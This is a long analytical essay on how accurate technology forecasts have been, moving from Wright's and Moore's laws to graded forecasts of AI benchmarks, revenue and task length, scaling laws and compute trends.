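The main alternative to Moore's law is Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of airplane manufacturing. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time *cumulative* production doubles, perhaps because manufacturers learn from experience. If annual production stops growing, the decline slows, whereas under Moore's law it continues at the same rate.

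Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 of the same technologies. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by using actual future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

Solar modules show why Wright's law, which relates price to cumulative production, is hard to tell apart from Moore's law, which relates price to time. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, the price fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Cumulative production doubled roughly every 2.2 years, so the price fell by about 11% a year, the same figure that Moore's law gives. When production grows at a steady rate, the doublings come at regular intervals, so both laws predict the same prices. Even if yearly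 production is erratic, the running total smooths out most of the variation.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, wind and solar would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Under plausible scenarios for that slowdown, Wright's law gives a solar cost of $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050, compared with $8 under Moore's law. They consider this gap small relative to the uncertainty in either forecast.

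Wright's law could also help a government decide whether to subsidize a technology, because it predicts how far costs would fall if production increased. But this works only if increased production causes the decline. Lower prices also increase sales, so production could rise as costs fall even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience.

### Forecasts of inventions

A cost curve doesn't show which products people will build or when. Researchers have graded old predictions to find out how well people forecast inventions.

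The best-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to an absurdity. About 45% had a high enough average rating to count as correct. The highest-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

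Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive in time, which would make them extremely overconfident. Without a baseline, it is harder to say whether 45% is a poor result in itself.

Albright's experts judged whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) graded forecasts on timing instead. It counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of longer ones were. Methods based on numerical data were the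 most accurate on timing. Expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, which suggests that experts are better at predicting *whether* something will happen than when.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), the study from the last section that Muehlhauser commissioned, applied the same rule to 423 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. It judged most forecasts by when something first happened. The success rate did not decline with lead time. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 37% beyond that, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses.

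However, the 30% rule gets more lenient as lead time increases. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven calendar years, while a 30-year forecast has a window of 19. Mullins assumed that a guessed event could fall anywhere in a 59-year span and calculated one average success rate for all lead times. On the same assumption, a guess would succeed about 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at 30. The forecasters' advantage over guessing would then be about 22 percentage points at ten years and about five at 30. This calculation is crude, but it casts doubt on the finding that lead time made no difference.

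This study's comparison of methods is also weak. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time and those based on expert opinion 17%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, and half the trend forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural populations, which change slowly.

### How lenient grading changes the answer

The most favorable results come from forecasts of military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluated 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army graded the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. The average score was 0.76. Of the forecasts, 81% were at least half right, and 89% pointed to an area where research had advanced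 and was still active.

Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, again put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

The gap between 76% and the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts exists mostly because the studies defined success differently. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any developed country had tested a complete prototype, even if it arrived many years early or no army had adopted it. They argue that adoption shouldn't be required because it depends on politics and war as well as technology. That is reasonable for planning research, but a soldier who expected to use the weapon in 2020 would grade the forecasts more harshly.

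Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. They treated "possible, if research goes well" as a plain statement that the technology would exist, which makes the grading stricter. But they discarded vague forecasts and had no baseline for how many of the rest were obvious in the 1990s. The score of 76% could therefore reflect great foresight or a list of weapons already in development.

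### Why computing forecasts did best

Forecasts about computing were more accurate than others in three of these studies. Albright found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts averaged 0.87 for accuracy on technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 on weapons, vehicles and armor. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain why from their data.

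Albright's explanation is that the cost of computing was already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could work out which uses would become affordable. This fits the cost data, in which the trend for transistors was strong relative to the noise. Forecasters had no comparable trend to extend for human hibernation. Fast progress also makes it easier to forecast whether something will exist by a fixed date, because a technology that improves a hundredfold can fall well short of expectations and still be good enough.

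Albright proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and Kott and Perconti say that the reasons for the difference are far from obvious. Forecasts about computing may also have been easier to get right, or vague enough for graders to be generous. Relying on exponential trends also doesn't guarantee success. Ray Kurzweil is famous for extrapolating exponential trends in computing, but the programmer Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, gave him an accuracy of 7%.

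Grading a list of predictions also doesn't account for inventions missing from the list. A forecaster could be right about every item and still omit the most important technology of the period. Kott and Perconti call this a more serious limitation than the subjectivity of their graders, because a country that fails to anticipate an important weapon could face a catastrophic surprise.

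## How accurate have people's forecasts of AI been?

One-year forecasts of AI's technical abilities were fairly accurate for 2025, but most forecasts for 2026, and most made two or more years ahead, were too low. Forecasts about physical tasks, jobs and public opinion have more often been too high. Nearly all the large errors come from the same few years of fast progress, so it is hard to tell whether forecasters have a lasting bias or all failed to predict the same change in pace.

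### Forecasts for 2025

In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people responded. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. Five of the questions in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems:

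| Quantity | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
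| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

In every row except the last, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than a forecast of "no change" would have been. Some of this skill came from news during the survey, when OpenAI announced a model, o3, that raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 72%. A "no change" forecast starting from that later SWE-bench score would have missed by 9 points, and the forecasters missed by 7.

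The forecast for annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19 billion.

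Survey respondents also forecast whether the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models would rise. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time would have scored.

Other short-range records show moderate success. Between 2018 and 2025, the annual State of AI Report made 69 forecasts, each for the following twelve months. It graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, but there is no baseline to compare these results with.

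Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that forecasts on the site Metaculus beat a baseline by 1.25 points on a set of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 that concerned AI. The baseline estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. Either AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus asked harder questions about it.

### Forecasts for 2026

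Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published new predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. One was about task length, which the AI testing organization METR defines as the time human experts need for software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. The best model at the time had a task length of 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

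In February, METR estimated the time horizon of the next model in the same family, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the 24-hour forecast now looked much too conservative, and guessed that the true year-end figure would exceed 100 hours.

METR's estimate was rough, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test contained only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A test cannot measure much further progress once a model can solve most of its longest tasks, so the 100-hour guess may be impossible to check.

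Cotra had also given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed these forecasts in August. AI systems had finished two Pokémon games and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. One of the 20% forecasts was for a paper in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue, and Cotra considered it fulfilled in spirit because AI systems had proved enough new theorems. But no AI had organized a wedding or matched the best players of a complex new card game. Overall, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

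The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up in 2025 to question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The test had only 15 problems, so the model needed to solve just five, and a few lucky answers would change the score a lot.

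In April and May 2026, the panel forecast task length at a stricter success rate of 80%. The best model's task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. It in effect continues the slower of the two trends that the data supported. The faster trend, a doubling every four months, would have given about 6.4 hours by December.

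In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of such forecasts, including his own for the panel. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd puts the figure at $100 billion by July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

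### The AI 2027 scenario

Some forecasters had expected even faster progress. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. They grade it by pace, so a grade of 50% means reality is moving half as fast as the story.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace of AI progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, SWE-bench scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI was forecast to be worth $500 billion in June but didn't reach that valuation until October. The forecast for OpenAI's revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion against an actual figure of about $20 billion.

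By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the grade to 70–90%. The largest error was in public concern about AI, which had barely changed in the survey the scenario used. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that events were ahead of the scenario in one respect. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. If so, AI was accelerating its own development five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. But METR's range for the speedup was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

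The forecasters graded their own scenario, and the grades depend on how they combined the items. For 2025, averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%. A grade below 100% does not mean their forecasts were too fast, because the scenario described the course they thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

The authors moved those dates later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the authors thought that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed it down.

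### Two to three years ahead

The best-documented forecasts at this range come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

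| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These averages look less damning when compared with what a calibrated forecaster would score. If each figure is the chance forecasters gave to a result at least as good, or as early, as the one that occurred, a calibrated forecaster would average about 50%, not 100%, because outcomes should land in the upper half of the forecast range half the time.

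If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they had been perfectly correlated, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four, respectively. The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about AI in this period, but four related questions are weak evidence about their judgment in general.

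They overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while their median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

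Across all 38 questions, individual participants were no more accurate than forecasts that assumed no change or a continued trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend. By the standard of the first section, the participants had little or no skill at forecasting two to three years ahead.

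This result applies to the whole set of questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or things that change slowly. A forecast of no change is hard to beat on such questions, but it would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even more than the forecasters had expected.

### Five years and more

In 2021, Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI's next five years called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it remarkably accurate but lists some misses. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also overestimated how much AI propaganda would grow. The forecast's record is impressive, but people remember it because it did well, and one success does not show how accurate five-year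 forecasts usually are.

Surveys of AI researchers avoid that problem because they record everyone's answers in advance. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and mostly different people. The table shows some of the median dates that Alexander reports, with the first six milestones graded in 2023:

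| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
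| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

By 2023, the first group looked well calibrated. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the median date and six that came later or were overdue. None of the second group's forecasts could have been late by 2023, because every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so its count of nine milestones early and none late doesn't show that it did far worse.

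The evidence against the second group is stronger. Researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so early, whereas well-calibrated forecasts would produce about three such cases among all 32 milestones. Some of the eight, including the poker result, had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT reached five more within three months, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

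Alexander suspects that many researchers chose a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem instead of forecasting a date. If so, the predicted dates would have slipped by six years between surveys, whereas real estimates would have stayed the same if researchers had learned nothing new. The median slip was three years. Someone who always answers "six years" will look accurate if the event happens six years after a survey, but inaccurate if surveyed again just before it happens.

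Forecasts about mathematics missed by the most years. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. The expert panel was less pessimistic, with its median member giving a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). According to Todd, AI appears to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

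### How much the wording matters

Forecasts of human-level AI are even less stable than the milestone dates. Grace's 2016 survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. For every *occupation*, the median answer was 2138. The answers differ by 77 years even though the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

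Asking for a date instead of a probability also changed the result. Researchers gave 2020 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of mastering one image-recognition task, but when asked for the probability that it would do so by 2026, they also said 50%.

The next edition, in October 2023, reached 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the researchers now saw an even chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within about 20 years, down from 45 years in the 2016 survey. Since the wording had barely changed, most of this drop probably reflects new opinions.

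Comparisons between different surveys are less reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates, but the oldest survey it cites gave a 50% chance by around mid-century, which is earlier than 2061. Analysts also have to interpret the answers, because each researcher gives only three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. They must fit a curve to each set of answers and decide how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

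A wording problem also affected the expert panel. One question described three scenarios for the speed of AI progress and asked what share of panelists in 2030 would say that each had come true. The first report presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. But a forecaster could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 30% of panelists to call it rapid. That forecaster would answer 30% for rapid progress while believing its probability is zero. Readers pointed this out in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute then corrected its report.

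### Forecasts that ran too fast

The most famous failed forecasts were too optimistic, and many came from people who lead the field. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong. Those four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, an Olympiad gold medal, came true. The site picks the most prominent claims, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate typical forecasts are.

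Three of the four failed forecasts had deadlines in 2025, and a forecast can miss its deadline by a few months or by decades. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were usually only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The radiologist forecast was wrong by much more. It was based on the assumption that a profession would disappear once AI could do its central task.

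AI has also learned physical tasks later than predicted, as the laundry forecasts show. Wladawsky-Berger reports that driverless cars made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and that the median expert on the panel expects 20% by the end of 2030. That would be a 74-fold increase in six years. The result will be a good test of whether experts still overestimate AI in the physical world.

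The experts' median forecast is that white-collar employment will grow by 2% by 2030, while some industry leaders have predicted overall unemployment of at least 10–20%. It is too early to check either forecast. Business adoption has so far slightly exceeded expectations. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

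People underestimated AI's test scores, mathematics and revenue, but they overestimated public concern, household robots and the speed at which whole occupations would change, so they don't underestimate AI in general. Even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected only about half the actual revenue, which counts against the view that AI impresses in tests but disappoints in use.

### Bias or noise?

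A forecaster who is always too low by the same amount can fix the problem by adding that amount. Errors that fall randomly on either side offer no such remedy. The average squared error separates the two:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

On the four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey that are scored from 0 to 100%, the forecasts were too low by 0.7, 12.6 and 20 points on three and too high by 7.1 points on the fourth. They were 6.6 points too low on average, and this bias accounts for 28% of the average squared error. Adding the same constant to every forecast could not have removed the other 72%. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, all four AI results exceeded expectations.

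Bias can also grow with lead time, so growing errors do not prove that forecasts are approaching a predictability horizon. Suppose task length doubles every four months and a forecaster thinks it doubles every seven. The forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.8 after eight months, 6 after two years and 86 after five. Correcting the doubling time would fix even the five-year forecast. But if the doubling time keeps changing unpredictably, no correction made today will be enough.

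Researchers need forecast errors from many separate periods to tell these cases apart, and the AI record lacks them. The tournament, the later researcher surveys and the expert panel mostly cover 2022 to 2026, and one unexpected acceleration in that period would make all their forecasts too low. Todd blames much of his own error on such an acceleration. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so his forecast fell between the old trend and the new one.

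The few cases outside this pattern suggest that a simple correction would be risky. Researchers in 2016 erred about equally in both directions. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks and too low on revenue. Lowering the 2026 benchmark forecasts in response would have made them even less accurate. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates later one year and earlier the next.

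Differences between groups may not last either. Superforecasters were more pessimistic about AI progress than experts in the 2022 tournament, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society about twice as much as the experts had. Adjusting superforecasters' AI forecasts upward because of the 2022 results may now correct for an error the superforecasters have already fixed.

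### Does short-run accuracy say anything about the long run?

The organizers of the 2022 tournament designed it partly to test whether the best short-range forecasters agreed about the distant future, since their shared opinion might be a good guide to questions that nobody can check yet. They compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with that person's estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate participants were about as worried about AI as the least accurate.

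The AI Digest survey gave a similar result. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about whether those scores have much to do with replacing human workers.

However, the tournament could not have revealed much of a link between accuracy and opinions about risk, because its most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Most of the 38 questions were also not about AI. The next large set of questions will be resolved in 2030 and includes one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AI has reached general human-level intelligence. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

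## Which measures of AI progress follow predictable trends?

Computing power, the errors that models make in training and broad measures of ability have all followed fairly smooth trends. Scores on single tests and the dates of particular discoveries are much harder to forecast. But even smooth trends can change pace. If the length of tasks that models could complete had kept growing as it did from 2019 to early 2025, the best model of February 2026 would have managed tasks of about three hours, but METR measured twelve hours. Few AI trends have been tested as forecasts more than about a year ahead.

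### Compute, chips and electricity

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the largest models, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Extrapolating from an estimate of this trend can still fail badly. In 2018, OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. If that pace had continued, GPT-4, released in March 2023, would have used several thousand times more compute than the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates it did.

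The early growth came partly from rising budgets, which can multiply quickly only while they are small. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year, spending on the largest run must grow 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion run becomes a $340 billion run within five years, and investors will stop funding the increases at some point before then.

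For the next two or three years, forecasters have firmer evidence than a trend. A data center that opens in 2028 needs a site, a grid connection and chips, and its owner has to arrange most of these years earlier, so forecasters can count building projects and chip orders. Companies also tell investors roughly what they will spend in the coming year. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together raised their capital spending, much of it for AI, from about $150 billion in 2023 to about $400 billion in 2025.

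Knowing how many AI chips there will be is not enough to predict what they will do. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Jason Li that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million copies of a leading model at once, or nearly 2 billion copies of a cheaper one. The highest figure is more than 60 times the lowest, mostly because of which model the chips run. It is also unclear whether there will be demand for that many copies.

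Plans can also fall through, and many could fail together. A war or trade ban that cut off advanced chips would affect every developer, as would a loss of investor confidence. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Even past chip supply is uncertain for individual countries. According to Stewart, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

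Electricity supply grows slowly because power plants and grid connections take years to build, so it can limit the growth of computing even when chips are available. Demand is harder to forecast. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that half of the American grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. In 2010, American data centers used about 2% of the country's electricity, and other digital equipment used far too little to bring the total close to half. Chips and cooling had become more efficient, and this can happen again.

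### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability. Researchers have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models and their training data grow, and they call such curves scaling laws. In 2022, a team at DeepMind fitted this one:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

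N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Compute grows with N times D, so ten times more compute allows about three times more parameters and three times more tokens, which lowers the loss to 1.86.

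Developers can therefore train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Such a curve holds for one design and one kind of data, and it can't be used to predict when anyone will build the larger model. OpenAI's prediction was therefore not a six-year forecast, even though the largest training runs, growing 4.5-fold a year, take about six years to grow 10,000-fold.

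Loss is also a poor guide to which tasks a model will be able to do. If a task takes 50 steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 8% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 61%. Steady improvement in accuracy per step therefore produces a sudden jump in the score for the whole task. Another reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a particular skill may affect the loss on only a tiny part of that text.

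OpenAI used smaller training runs to predict GPT-4's success on part of a programming test. On another task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern. Since then, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a language model further by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The resulting gains don't appear in the original loss curve.

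### Task length: a hindcast

METR measures ability more directly. It gives a model several attempts at each task in a large set, estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and β is how steeply the model's chance of success drops as tasks get longer. The model's task length, h, is the value of t at which that chance is 50%.

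In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) applied this method to leading models from GPT-2, which had a task length of 2 seconds, to o3, which had a task length of 110 minutes. They found that task length had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. As a check, they fitted a separate trend to 2023–25 alone, without the shortest tasks, and it agreed with the trend since 2019.

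We can test the trend against models released after METR first published it in March 2025. The best model at that time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a task length of about an hour. The table starts from that hour and applies two doubling times from the paper, the long-run 207 days and the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models alone. The measurements come from METR's revised task set.

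| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, 207-day doubling | Forecast, 143-day doubling | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 1.7 hours | 2.2 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 3.2 hours | 5.4 hours | 12.0 hours |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the long-run trend's forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8 and the faster trend's by a factor of 2.2, compared with a factor of 12 for a forecast of no change. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain the whole miss, because even the fastest doubling time in the paper's 95% range gives a forecast of 4.2 hours, while METR's range for the model starts at 5.3 hours.

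The stricter measure, which requires 80% success, also rose faster than its earlier trend predicted. Starting from about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling time of 204 days gives a little over an hour for early May 2026. METR's figure that spring was 3.1 hours.

Some people expected even faster growth and overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls taking seriously the arguments for a jump to 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task set. The AI 2027 scenario included a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read the curve's prediction for the end of 2025 as 4 hours at 80% success, which is more than METR measured even the following spring.

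### Has task length sped up?

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Forecasts depend heavily on which period's trend they extend. In 2025, AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* noted that AI would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) in 2030 on the long-run trend, but in 2027 on the trend since 2024. If the starting point is instead Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the date is spring 2028 with a 207-day doubling time and early 2027 with an 89-day one.

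Some of the apparent speedup comes from changes to the test. When METR revised its task set, the estimated task length rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models hadn't changed.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in early 2023, so the models that followed could reach 30 minutes with relatively little improvement. This cannot explain the later rise from one hour to twelve, which is above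 the range where difficulty is nearly constant.

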